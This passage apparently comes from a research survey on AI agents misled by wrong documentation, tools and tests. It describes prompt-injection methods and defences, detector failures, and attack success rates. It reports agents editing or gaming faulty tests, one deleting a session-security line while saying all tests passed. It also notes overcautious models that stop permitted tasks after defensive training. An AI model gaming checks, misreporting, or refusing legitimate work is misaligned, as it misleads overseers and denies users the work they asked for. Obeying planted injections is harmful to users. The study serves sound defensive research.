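One of their tasks was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Answers are scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer, up to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with true evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when the researchers replaced the evidence with paragraphs from other pages. Testing only a working tool would have shown that it doubles the score, but not that it can leave the agent much worse off than relying on memory when it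 returns the wrong paragraphs.

These three scores show how reliable a tool needs to be. Let T be the score with true evidence, N the score with none and M the score with misleading evidence, and let q be the share of tasks in which the evidence is misleading. If the agent can't tell which tasks those are, using the tool beats ignoring it when

(1 − q)T + qM > N, or q < (T − N) / (T − M)

| Task and model | True | None | Misleading | Use the tool if q is below |
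|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Llama could answer so few questions from memory that it should have used almost any search tool. GPT-4o could answer many, so it should have stopped using the tool once a fifth of the tasks came with misleading evidence.

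Detecting bad evidence may not help much, because an agent whose misleading evidence is removed still has to fall back on the answer it would give with no evidence. Even a perfect filter would therefore raise the score by N − M on each affected task. From the same scores, that is 49.9 points for GPT-4o, 17.6 for Qwen and only 2.8 for Llama. Removing true evidence by mistake lowers the score by T − N, or 36.2 points for Llama. Llama would therefore lose more from one wrongly rejected page than it would gain from rejecting a dozen misleading ones.

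Zhang and colleagues observed something like this when they had agents repeat each query and accept the evidence only if the answers were consistent. This filter caught nearly all the misleading evidence for Qwen but raised its score only modestly, and it made Llama's results worse. Warning the agents that the tool might be unreliable helped slightly. A more detailed analysis also suggested that the fallback limited performance, but this result didn't consistently meet the threshold they had set in advance.

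F1 gives no credit for "I don't know", so it understates what rejection is worth to a user. An agent with no answer of its own can still say so or ask someone. But the SMeL Test showed that models in this situation often repeat a bad source.

The scores for misleading evidence also combine two failures, believing something false and running out of steps while still searching. GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 out of a possible 8 steps when its evidence came from other pages, so it was probably still searching when many runs ended. A version with more plausible distractors, taken from pages related to the question, is closer to a real search error. Qwen scored 9.5 on that version, still well below its score with no evidence. An agent can recover from one misleading search if later ones are accurate, and Qwen's score recovered to 39.1 in that case.

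### Do stronger models defer more?

Wang and Vemuri (2026) argue in *When the Tool Decides* that stronger models defer more to their tools. Their agents sorted scientific papers into 40 subjects using a graph neural network, a program that learns from the links between items, here citations. Averaged over three groups of papers, the Qwen2.5 agents agreed with the network 60% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion.

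The smallest of these models may have agreed with the network less often because it used the tool badly. Its answers were less accurate than the network's, so it lost accuracy when it disagreed. Mistral and OLMo models of 7 billion parameters agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time, and they also did worse than the network alone. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model defers, and a model that defers less doesn't necessarily have better judgement.

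Wang and Vemuri also measured how deference affected accuracy. Among papers whose citations mostly led to papers on the same subject, the network was right 71% of the time. A different agent, which looked up the subjects of neighbouring papers, was right 81% of the time. The first agent didn't have that lookup tool, although Wang and Vemuri describe it as a better alternative that the agent ignored. Without the network, the first agent would have had to classify each paper from its title and abstract, which was less accurate than the network in all three groups.

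A fairer criticism is that the agent hardly looked for signs of error. It could also ask for a score meant to show when the network was likely to be wrong, but in 83% of cases the largest model made only one call, to get the network's answer. The score may not have helped, however. Wang and Vemuri trained selectors to choose between the network and its alternatives using signals such as the network's confidence, and found no overall gain.

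In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer false results than smaller models in the same family. Gemma-4 adopted 61.4% of false summaries at 12 billion parameters and 22.5% at 31 billion. One exception was GPT-OSS, which adopted slightly more false code output at 120 billion parameters than at 20 billion.

How a developer trained the model seems to matter more than how capable the model is. Three models solved almost the same share of the arithmetic problems without a tool: 94.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 93.6% for GPT-5.4 nano and 93.0% for Muse Glimmer. With a faulty executor, Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the tool's output in 8.3% of cases, GPT-5.4 nano in 60.4% and Muse Glimmer in 4.9%.

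### How far an agent can trust its own tests

Coding agents test their own work before they finish. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how informative those tests are. They ran ten agents on command-line tasks and identified when each agent first had a complete solution. They then rebuilt that solution in a fresh environment, ran the benchmark's official tests on it, and compared the outcome with the agent's own checks.

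The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. Their checks exposed a fault in 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the correct ones. These averages imply that about 31 of every 100 first solutions were correct. The agents would pass 28 of those 31. They would find a fault in 42 of the 69 wrong ones and pass nearly all of the other 27. Only about half of the roughly 55 solutions that passed would be correct, and Luo and colleagues report a figure of 51.5%.

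A failed check was much stronger evidence than a successful one. When an agent found a fault, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. A check usually covers only part of a task, so a single failure can show that a solution is wrong, while a pass shows only that it is right on the points the agent tested.

Rejecting a bad solution, like rejecting bad evidence, helps only if the agent can produce something better, and agents often did not. They repaired 49.4% of the wrong solutions in which they had found a fault, with individual agents ranging from 23.7% to 75.7%.

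Luo and colleagues improved on this with training. A smaller model wrote a first solution, then a stronger model tested and repaired it. The researchers trained the smaller model only on the stronger model's testing and repairs, using about 7,500 examples. Success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training on the stronger model's work from start to finish raised them by only 1.1 to 8.6 points and greatly reduced performance on a different coding benchmark. The first method may work better because the smaller model practices fixing the kinds of mistakes it makes.

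### When the specification is right and the test is wrong

Sometimes the document is correct and the agent should reject the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation by changing tests in existing coding benchmarks to conflict with the specification. For example, if a function should count 2 numbers, the altered test might require 3. The agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

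GPT-5 still made the tests pass in 76% of the tasks from real software projects, but in only 2.9% of the short programming problems. Zhong and colleagues call every such pass cheating. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheats on 81% of similar tasks from real projects.

These rates don't measure how often a model believes the wrong test. OpenAI's models mostly added an exception for the tested input, which leaves the program correct everywhere else. Anthropic's models mostly edited the test. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized that a test was wrong to require two references to the same Python class to be different. It explained the error and broke the rule against editing tests to correct it.

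Other agents changed the program itself to match the test. Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated names for two database settings. A faulty test required the old name to take priority, so the model wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. In a more dangerous case described by Biyani and Dvijotham, a task asked an agent to keep a line that resets a user's session identifier to prevent an attacker from hijacking the session. The agent deleted the line to satisfy a faulty test and reported that all tests passed.

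Clear instructions and the option to flag the problem both reduced cheating. In a version of the short problems where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when the prompt told it to follow the specification and pass all tests, but in only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain. That instruction was much less effective on contradictory tests in real projects, where GPT-5 still cheated in 54% of cases. Letting it end the task by flagging the problem for a person lowered this to 9%. The same option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

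Tests can also be wrong by accident. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes an automatically generated test that typed into a web page before the page was ready to receive input. No real user would have typed so fast, so the error was in the test, but the agent made the test pass by changing the program to bypass the framework's normal input handling.

Biyani and Dvijotham try to find such conflicts before an agent starts work. Their system, SpecGuard, has a model turn the task description into a precise specification without seeing the tests, so a wrong test can't influence it. The system then translates the tests separately, and the proof checker Lean checks whether any program could satisfy both. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard found 57% of the planted conflicts and proved 51%. It wrongly judged 8.1% of the faulty tasks to be sound, compared with 39.8% when the same model judged each task without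 SpecGuard. It gave no verdict on about a third of the faulty tasks and raised false alarms on 6.0% of the sound ones. Of 22 wrong tests from real projects, it found nine, judged one to be sound and gave no verdict on twelve.

The proof shows that the specification and the tests, as translated, can't both be satisfied, but not which of them is wrong. SpecGuard assumes that the task description is correct, so if the description were stale, it would flag a correct test in the same way.

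*TestSuiteBench* (2026) is a benchmark of tests that agents write from specifications. When a test fails on the reference program, the test may be wrong, or the specification may be misleading or not cover the case. A judge who blames a misleading specification must quote the sentence at fault word for word and give the program output that contradicts it. The benchmark discards the verdict if the quotation isn't exact. The payment agent could meet the same requirement by reporting the manual's line about dollars together with the $1.00 receipt, and let the company decide which to correct.

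## How honest errors resemble prompt injection, and how they differ

The payment manual gives the wrong unit because nobody updated it. An attacker could have put the same wrong unit there, or added an instruction for the agent to do something else. In all three cases, the text comes from an outside source and the agent has good reason to read it.

### Three versions of one manual

The stale manual described earlier is an honest error. It still gives the unit as dollars after a switch to cents, so the company loses $49.50 on a $50 order.

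Someone could also plant the same false sentence deliberately. Suppose the agent reads a copy of the manual that the public can edit, and someone who wants cheap goods changes "cents" to "dollars". The agent loses the same $49.50.

In the prompt-injection version, the unit is correct, but someone has added a line telling AI agents to email the customer list to an outside address. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, defines indirect prompt injection as putting malicious instructions into data or tools that a model uses while it answers a user, so the attacker never has to talk to the model. Documentation suits this attack because readers expect it to contain commands. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) presents a test set built from 500 real README files, the introductory pages of software projects, by adding harmful instructions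 to the setup or requirements sections.

| | Honest error | Planted misinformation | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To inform | To create a false belief | To make the agent act for the attacker |
| Usual form | Statement | Statement | Command |
| Where it appears | Wherever upkeep failed | Where it pays and looks plausible | Wherever the agent will read it |
| Other sources | Copies repeat it, independent sources contradict it | The attacker may plant agreeing pages | The attacker may plant copies |
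| The agent's check | Fails only by accident | The attacker may falsify the result | The text may also target the checker |

Researchers disagree about whether planted misinformation is a kind of prompt injection. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate categories of attack. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into forming beliefs, forming intentions and getting permission to act. In those terms, a false unit would corrupt a belief, while a planted command would corrupt an intention.

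Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, distinguish injection from misinformation by what the source has authority to settle, regardless of wording. A buyer who cites a false refund policy in a dispute is injecting, even without giving a command, because buyers don't set refund policy. If the user only wants to know the buyer's reason for the refund, a lie about the reason is misinformation. By this test, a false unit in the official manual is also misinformation, because the manual is the accepted source for units. The agent needs independent evidence to detect it, as it does for an honest error.

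### What an attacker changes

Honest errors cluster where software has recently changed, but nobody selects them for their ability to get past the agent. An attacker can choose errors that the agent is likely to accept. In ClashEval, models adopted a false value more readily when it was close to the true one, which suggests that an attacker would do better with small changes than large ones.

An attacker may also control the check. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 manuals were wrong, and the sandbox test missed 5 of them. Suppose an attacker planted 10 of the 50 errors and can make the sandbox print whatever receipt the manual predicts. The test now misses 14 errors: 4 of the 40 honest ones and all 10 planted ones. Repeating the test won't expose the planted errors, but a bank statement would if the attacker can't alter it too. Two checks are independent against honest errors if they fail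 for different reasons, but against an attacker, they must also not be under the same person's control.

Checking whether sources agree has a similar weakness. An honest error spreads by copying, but another document usually contradicts it, such as a release note announcing the switch to cents. An attacker can supply pages that agree with the false one, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition sways models more than it should.

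Intent also affects what the agent should do after it finds the error. If a line is stale, the agent has some reason to doubt other lines of the same age, but if it was planted, the agent has reason to doubt everything the same person could have edited, including lines that look correct. An agent that treats a planted "dollars" as a typo, corrects the amount and reads on is still exposed to any other lines that person planted.

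However, false statements don't always mislead models. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claimed that someone had already audited the code. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

### Why ranking doesn't stop false statements

The instruction hierarchy ranks tool output below the user's instructions, so a model trained on it should ignore a command planted in that output to email the customer list. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this training reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that such defences are difficult because they try to add a distinction between instructions and data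 to a technology that doesn't have one.

Even a perfect ranking of instructions wouldn't apply to "the amount field is in dollars", because that sentence isn't an instruction. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap with 90 tasks in simulated offices, software projects and marketplaces. In one task, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence is written to get the agent to refund $1,074.99.

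The researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied how the planted text tried to bring it about. The text could give the agent a goal ("Issue a refund of $1,074.99"), misstate the current facts ("The authorized refund total is $1,074.99"), or reinterpret a correct figure, for example by claiming that $899.99 excludes a repair allowance. Other versions targeted the agent's rules, its available actions or the consequences it expected. The table shows average attack success over five models, the newest being GLM-5.

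| Defence | Planted goals | False claims about current facts | All attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Mark tool output as data | 12.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Remove suspected injections | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Restrict tool calls by policy | 12.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Track where each value came from | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

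Marking tool output as data did nothing against false claims about current facts. The removal defence uses a model to cut suspicious text from tool output. In the two models the researchers examined closely, it completely removed 78% to 85% of planted goals but only 26% to 34% of false facts and reinterpretations. Reinterpretations still succeeded 9.5% of the time. Policies on tool calls also did little, because a refund is the right action and only the amount is wrong. The payment agent likewise took the right action with the wrong amount. Tracking the origin of each value stopped nearly all attacks, but also most legitimate work.

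In about 99% of the cases where Zhang and colleagues' agents explicitly resisted the planted text, they cited the source the user had named. This protection doesn't depend on recognizing an attack, so it should also work when a buyer is honestly mistaken about the policy. But every request in the benchmark named a better source than the planted text, whereas the source that normally settles the question for the payment agent is the manual itself.

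Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found that detectors also struggle with claims. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In only one email of each pair, the clause claimed that the user's email assistant already had authority to act, for example under company policy. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, scored 0.43 and 0.59.

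The pair also argue informally that no fixed rule can solve the problem. A false statement that the department head has approved a refund can look exactly like a true one, so a rule that blocks the false statement will also block true ones. The argument depends on the agent having no way to verify the claim when it decides. An agent that can look up the approval, or send a test charge to a sandbox the attacker doesn't control, has a better chance of telling true statements from false ones.

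### Distrusting everything a tool returns

A developer could instead train a model to stop acting on directions in tool output altogether. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that existing defensive training can have roughly this effect. In one example, a user asks for a password change and a tool returns a verification code. The original model uses the code and finishes the task. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was instructed to complete the task without help.

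The likely cause is that the training repeatedly pushes the model away from following planted directions in tool output, but gives it few examples of legitimate directions that it should follow. Dhouib and colleagues illustrate the failure with 11 tasks that contained no attack. The original models completed all 11. Models trained with SecAlign++, a defence that uses pairs of better and worse responses, left 6 unfinished, and those trained with ordinary fine-tuning completed none. The researchers picked or designed these tasks to show the failure, so the counts don't indicate how common it is.

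Their alternative, RAISED, has two stages. A frozen copy of the model first invents small tasks with working tools, many of which require it to act on guidance from a tool, such as an error message that names the correct record. It solves the tasks and then, in a separate role, writes injections for the tool outputs without seeing the user's request. In the second stage, a trainable copy learns to behave as the frozen copy did on the clean text, even when its own text contains an injection. Training minimizes the sum over positions i of

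D(qᵢ ‖ p(· | h′ᵢ))

Here qᵢ is the frozen model's probability distribution for the next token after the clean history, and p is the trainable model's distribution after h′ᵢ, which is either the clean history or the same history with injections added. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. A model that ignored all tool output would score badly, because the frozen model used the legitimate parts.

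The researchers tested the method on three benchmarks of planted instructions. On InjecAgent, at most 1% of the attacks succeeded even against the original Gemma-4-12B, so the table gives that model's results only on the other two. AgentDyn is the harder test of the two, because its tasks may also contain outside instructions that the agent should follow.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
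|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| AgentDojo, RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| AgentDyn, original | 53.4% | 61.7% | 55.5% |
| AgentDyn, SecAlign++ | 1.0% | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| AgentDyn, RAISED | 1.6% | 60.0% | 55.5% |

RAISED gave about the same protection as SecAlign++ and kept nearly all of the original model's usefulness. Its advantage in usefulness depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the SecAlign++ version completed slightly more AgentDyn tasks than the original, so defensive training doesn't always reduce usefulness. All of these attacks were fixed in advance. An attempt to test attacks that adapt to the defended model failed for technical reasons, and Dhouib and colleagues leave open how well the defenses would resist them.

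RAISED can't help with honest errors, because its training target is the original model's behaviour on text that nobody has tampered with, which includes outdated manuals. If the original model sends 50 because the manual lists amounts in dollars, the trained copy learns to do the same. The researchers acknowledge that the method preserves the original model's mistakes.

Defensive training may also make a model less likely to report a problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarize emails containing planted instructions and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed any of the instructions, but Llama 3.3 flagged 89.8% of them, while a version trained to resist injection flagged only 54.6%. When a manual is out of date, the user mainly needs the model to report the error, because ignoring the manual doesn't get it corrected.

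### Detectors built for one problem and used on the other

If honest errors and attacks leave similar traces in a model, a detector trained on the errors might also work under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) tested this in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* using probes trained on ordinary runs. The probes predicted whether a tool call would be wrong from the model's internal state just before the call.

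For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC was almost the same on ordinary runs (0.695) and under prompt injection (0.702). Under another attack, called system override, it dropped to 0.431, which means the probe ranked correct calls as riskier than wrong ones more often than not. A simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about the words of its own call, still scored 0.758. The probes for the two other models also did worst under system override, scoring 0.575 and 0.621.

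A developer therefore can't assume that such a probe will keep working under attack. The result also provides little evidence about false documents, because the probes targeted mistakes in the agent's own calls, such as choosing the wrong tool or omitting an argument. An agent that trusts a wrong manual may make the wrong call with full confidence, and neither kind of signal would necessarily reveal the error.

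Comparing a tool's description with its code is more promising. In *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, Song, Dai and Tao (2026) collected 503 tools, 377 of which had instructions planted in their descriptions. A model summarized what each tool's code did, without relying on the description. It then checked whether the description asked for or promised anything beyond that summary.

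With Qwen3-14B, the method classified 93.8% of the tools correctly. It missed 3.5% of the planted instructions and wrongly flagged 12.7% of the 126 benign tools, while a model that read only the descriptions flagged 91.3% of the benign tools. The paper's error analysis lists 16 misses and 15 false alarms, which would make the method's rates 4.2% and 11.9%.

Fourteen of the 15 false alarms came from non-malicious descriptions that overstated what the code did, such as a "detailed" analysis where the code only formatted some text. These cases weren't attacks, but the defence had often correctly detected bad documentation. Overstated descriptions were also the most common mismatch in the earlier survey of real MCP servers. So this defence also works on honest errors, because it detects disagreement between the description and the code no matter who caused it.

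For the same reason, an alarm is weak evidence of malicious intent. Three quarters of the tools in the test contained an attack. If only one tool in 1,000 did, the same error rates would produce about 131 alarms on benign tools for each attack caught. Blocking every flagged tool would then mostly block the work of developers who had been careless, not malicious.

The method also needs the source code, which the payment agent doesn't have because the service runs on the company's computers. Song and colleagues assume that the code is harmless, but an attacker who wrote both the code and the description could make them agree. In two cases the planted instructions disrupted the checking model, which then gave no usable verdict. An honest error in a description doesn't disrupt whoever checks it.

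### Harmless text that a model obeys

A document can also act as an injection when nobody has planted anything in it. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a demo chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation for LLM, Willison's software for running language models. When someone asked it for the meaning of life, it replied as "a witty gerbil".

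The documentation contained nothing about the meaning of life, but this kind of search always returns the closest passages it can find. Here it apparently returned release notes that demonstrated a new feature with the prompt "Pretend to be a witty gerbil". The notes were accurate and the example was harmless. The notes also included a gerbil's replies, so the chatbot may have been imitating the example instead of obeying it, but either way it treated quoted text as a guide to its own behaviour.

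That case was only funny, and the chatbot had no tools that could do damage. But documents often quote commands, including dangerous ones. When Google scanned a public archive of web pages for prompt injections, many of the matches came from research papers, educational posts and security articles about them. An agent that obeyed an attack quoted in one of these would carry out what the author only meant to explain.

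Some site owners address AI agents on purpose without meaning harm. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found pranks, such as telling an agent to "Tweet like a bird", and requests that AI summaries remind readers to check the facts. A filter that removes every command would remove real attacks, but it would also remove these instructions and the installation steps in an ordinary manual.

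The stale test command in pyflow's instruction file is another honest error phrased as a command. Agents nearly always ran it. Giving tool output lower priority doesn't help here, because the file has the same priority as a user's message.

### Are honest errors a fair test of resistance to attack?

Developers could use documentation errors to test how well agents resist attack. Real errors are plentiful, and nobody has to write harmful text to collect them. An agent that fails such a test has a security problem. If a stale page says a payment API takes dollars when it takes cents, and the agent charges 50 cents instead of $50, it will make the same mistake when an attacker writes that sentence there, since the model receives identical text. The test can also show whether the agent looks for a second source, runs a check and acts on the result. These habits also help against planted misinformation.

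Passing a test on honest errors is much weaker evidence that an agent will resist prompt injection. An agent that catches 98 of 100 honest errors appears to fail 2% of the time, but an attacker who can try different wordings beforehand needs only one that works. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests of an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated loop that worked on the context of the request succeeded 96.7% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an attacking model trained against a defender raised its success rate against the original Qwen3-8B from 55.8% to 92.6%. Against GPT-5, which it had never trained on, the rate rose from 12.3% to 22.5%.

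Honest errors of fact involve no planted commands, so an agent might check every unit in the manual and still obey a planted command to email the customer list. Conversely, a model trained with RAISED can resist nearly all the planted commands in a benchmark and still trust a stale page as much as it did before training.

A better test could start with the honest error and add the attacker's advantages one at a time. The agent would first get the stale manual and a working sandbox. In later runs, the testers would add a second page that repeats the mistake, then make the sandbox return the receipt that the manual predicts, and finally choose the false line by trying many on the same model. Some runs would need a correct manual, to catch agents that reject every document.

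## Agents that test a document before relying on it

Agents seldom test a document on their own initiative. Gao and Chen found that agents ran few tests soon after reading a document, and in none of the recorded sessions did they find an agent consulting a document to validate its work. A developer who wants such checks has to write them into the agent's instructions or build them into the software around the model.

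### The procedure, run on the payment manual

These steps combine parts of several designs, and none of the studies below tests all of them together.

1. Extract the claim that the action depends on. To charge a customer correctly, the payment agent needs one line of the manual to be true: that the amount field is in dollars. It should note the scope too, here US orders on the live service's current version.

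2. Estimate how reliable the claim is and what a mistake would cost. The agent starts with 0.95 trust in the manual, and the expensive mistake is overcharging a customer by $4,950. If no result could change its next action, it should skip the test.

3. Choose a safe test and write down what each answer would look like. With amount=100 in the sandbox, a receipt for $100.00 means dollars and one for $1.00 means cents. Anything else, including a bare "success", is inconclusive.

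4. Run the test and compare. The receipt is for $1.00, which lowers the agent's trust in "dollars" to about 0.30.

5. Act, ask or stop. A 30% chance of a $4,950 overcharge is too high, so the agent asks the payment company. Support confirms that the field has been in cents since an update, and the agent sends 5000 for a $50 order.

6. Record the correction with its evidence, and tell whoever maintains the manual.

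Step 3 comes before the test because an agent that has already seen the receipt can find an explanation for almost any result. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes a prompt for a reviewer that checks an agent's finished work, and the prompt warns of two traps that apply here. A proxy check is one that a wrong answer could pass, such as looking for the "success" response. A shared mistake occurs when the checker repeats the error it is looking for, as the sandbox would if its programmers had copied the unit from the manual. The prompt also tells the reviewer to work out the expected answer from the specification. That is sensible for checking a program, but an agent testing a manual also needs to predict the result if the manual is wrong.

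A test can also fail because of a mistake in the agent's own request. *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (2026) describes a system that writes tools for phone apps, tests them and repairs the ones that fail. Its repair prompt includes a warning that a failure caused by a nonexistent record or an invalid value doesn't by itself prove that the tool is defective. Similarly, a sandbox error wouldn't refute "dollars" if the agent had sent an invalid currency code.

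The correction in step 6 needs careful wording, because later agents will read it as documentation. If it said "Multiply the price by 100", an agent following it would charge ¥500,000 for a ¥5,000 order, since yen have no smaller unit in use. A longer version, "In the sandbox, amount=100 gave a $1.00 receipt, and support confirmed cents for US orders", includes only what the agent found out.

### Which tests are safe

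The agent could run a read-only test, such as opening the code that handles the amount or looking up a recent order that the shop has already settled. If the shop sent 5000 and the bank received $50, the field is in cents. A settled order is better evidence than the sandbox receipt because it comes from the live service. But a new shop has no past orders, and an order from before the last update would show the old unit. Reading can also do harm if the query sends private data to an outside server.

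A sandbox test changes only a copy, so its result applies to the live service only as far as the two match.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) counts a change as reversible only if the agent's software can restore the earlier state from its own snapshot, without anyone else's cooperation. A database change with rollback qualifies, but an email doesn't. By this standard, a live card charge is irreversible even if the shop can refund it, because the refund depends on other companies. The agent should therefore get approval before testing the live service with a small charge to the company's own card.

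The agent also has to know which tools are safe to try. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends MCP annotations, which disclose whether a tool makes destructive changes. But an annotation is also documentation, usually from the same developer. The trading tool that was documented as waiting for approval but submitted orders immediately could also have been labeled safe, and an agent shouldn't test that label by placing an order.

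Sometimes an agent can't test a claim safely. Suppose a manual states that deleting a customer's account keeps the invoices, and there is no sandbox or backup. The agent can ask the vendor, or export the invoices first so that it no longer depends on the claim. If it can do neither, it should stop before deleting the account. The reviewer's prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* has a suitable rule, which is to report the item as "unverified" with the reason and never assume that it works.

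### Choosing what to check

A long task depends on many claims, and testing all of them would leave no time for the work. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a way to choose, called EnvProbe. Their agent keeps a list of beliefs about its surroundings, such as whether a tool is available or a door is open. At each step it either acts or probes, which reveals the true value of one belief. It ranks the beliefs by

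priority = c + d + s + u

where each term lies between 0 and 1. The belief's importance to the task is c, and d is how closely the next action depends on it. The time since the agent last checked the belief is s, which reaches its maximum after ten steps, and u is 1 minus the agent's stated confidence. If the highest score reaches a set threshold and the agent has probes left, it probes that belief, replaces the old value with the observed one and plans again.

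For a payment agent about to charge a card, the unit would score close to 1 on both c and d, but its u would be only 0.05 because the agent trusts the manual. An agent that checked only what it was unsure about might test the length limit on order notes instead of the unit.

Song and Cai prove this point in general. Let E be the set of beliefs that are wrong, and let C be the wrong beliefs whose uncertainty is at or below some threshold. An agent that probes only beliefs above the threshold can find at most this share of its errors:

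1 − |C| / |E|

An agent that never tests the claims it is confident about can't find the errors among them. If it is confident about six of its ten wrong beliefs, it can find at most four of the ten, however many probes it has. We can't infer from this limit how common confident errors are. Reading official documents probably makes them more common, because an official page gives an agent a reason to feel sure of a claim that is wrong.

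The experiments used GPT-4o mini, now an old model, in three small simulated worlds. In a world of tools that depend on one another, EnvProbe ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct, compared with 31.3% for an agent that probed at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. Removing importance from the score in the tool world lowered accuracy by 15.9 points, and removing dependency lowered it by 12.1. Removing the agent's stated uncertainty raised accuracy by 5.8 points but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%.

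Song and Cai explain the drop in success by the cost of probing. If a task needs K useful actions, the agent has H steps and makes P probes, and each action has at most a probability η of being useful, then

P(success) ≤ η(H − P) / K

With 20 steps, 12 probes, 10 necessary actions and η = 0.8, the chance of success is at most 64%. The bound is correct, but it may not explain this result. Dropping a term can only lower a belief's score, so if the threshold stays the same, the agent should tend to probe less often.

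There is also little evidence that probing beats not probing. The main comparison is with probing at regular intervals. In a separate comparison on the spatial worlds, an agent that never probed got 38.7% of its beliefs right, compared with 34.1% for EnvProbe. That comparison's table gives two different scores for the uncertainty-based policy, so its rows may come from different sets of runs. In the tool world, where EnvProbe had its largest gain, the researchers counted none of its probes as useful, which they attribute to limitations in how they scored the procedural beliefs.

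EnvProbe assumes that a probe returns the truth, but a sandbox receipt may be wrong. The agent would replace "dollars" with whatever the receipt implied and reset the time since its last check to zero. If the receipt was wrong, the new error would start with a low priority for rechecking.

### Rewriting the document from experience

An agent that discovers how a tool really works can correct the tool's documentation so that later agents don't have to work this out themselves. Hallinan and colleagues built ToolObserver to do this. One model acts as the agent, and another, the editor, revises the tool descriptions. The agent may start with no documentation.

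When many tasks share the same tools, ToolObserver works offline, before the tools go into use:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, while the software records its reasoning, its calls and what the tools return.
2. The editor reads these records in small batches, together with the correct answers or another measure of success. For each batch it drafts new descriptions based on what worked and what failed.
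3. In a second pass, the editor merges the drafts and keeps only the rules that appear consistently across batches.
4. The agent tries the tasks again with the new descriptions, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

When the tools are new and there is only one task, ToolObserver works online. The agent attempts the task, then the editor uses the tools' responses to revise their descriptions. They repeat this until the editor makes no more changes or they reach the round limit. The editor never sees the correct answer in this mode.

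The accompanying benchmark has three parts. In the first, an agent makes simple function calls, such as fetching the weather, with the function names scrambled and the documentation removed or cut down. In the second, it plays chess by choosing among unlabelled programs that suggest moves. In the third, it does hard web research with anonymous search tools that each cover a different subject.

Hallinan and colleagues report that ToolObserver improved on earlier methods by an average of 18.6%, with the largest gains on function calls. With the documentation removed and the names scrambled, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks using ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% using those from Play2Prompt, which tests each tool separately before the task begins. When GPT-5 had the original descriptions but no information about parameters, it called the functions without arguments and completed none of the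 tasks. ToolObserver raised the completion rate to 86%, close to the 95% achieved with perfect documentation.

The results were weaker for tools that are hard to describe. GPT-5 chose the best chess program for the stage of the game 23.5% of the time without documentation, 40.1% with ToolObserver and 64.4% with perfect documentation. In web research with an added general search tool, ToolObserver raised accuracy from 21.8% to 22.1%, while perfect documentation gave 27.8%. ToolObserver therefore recovered only about 5% of the gap, although the paper describes this as "a significant portion".

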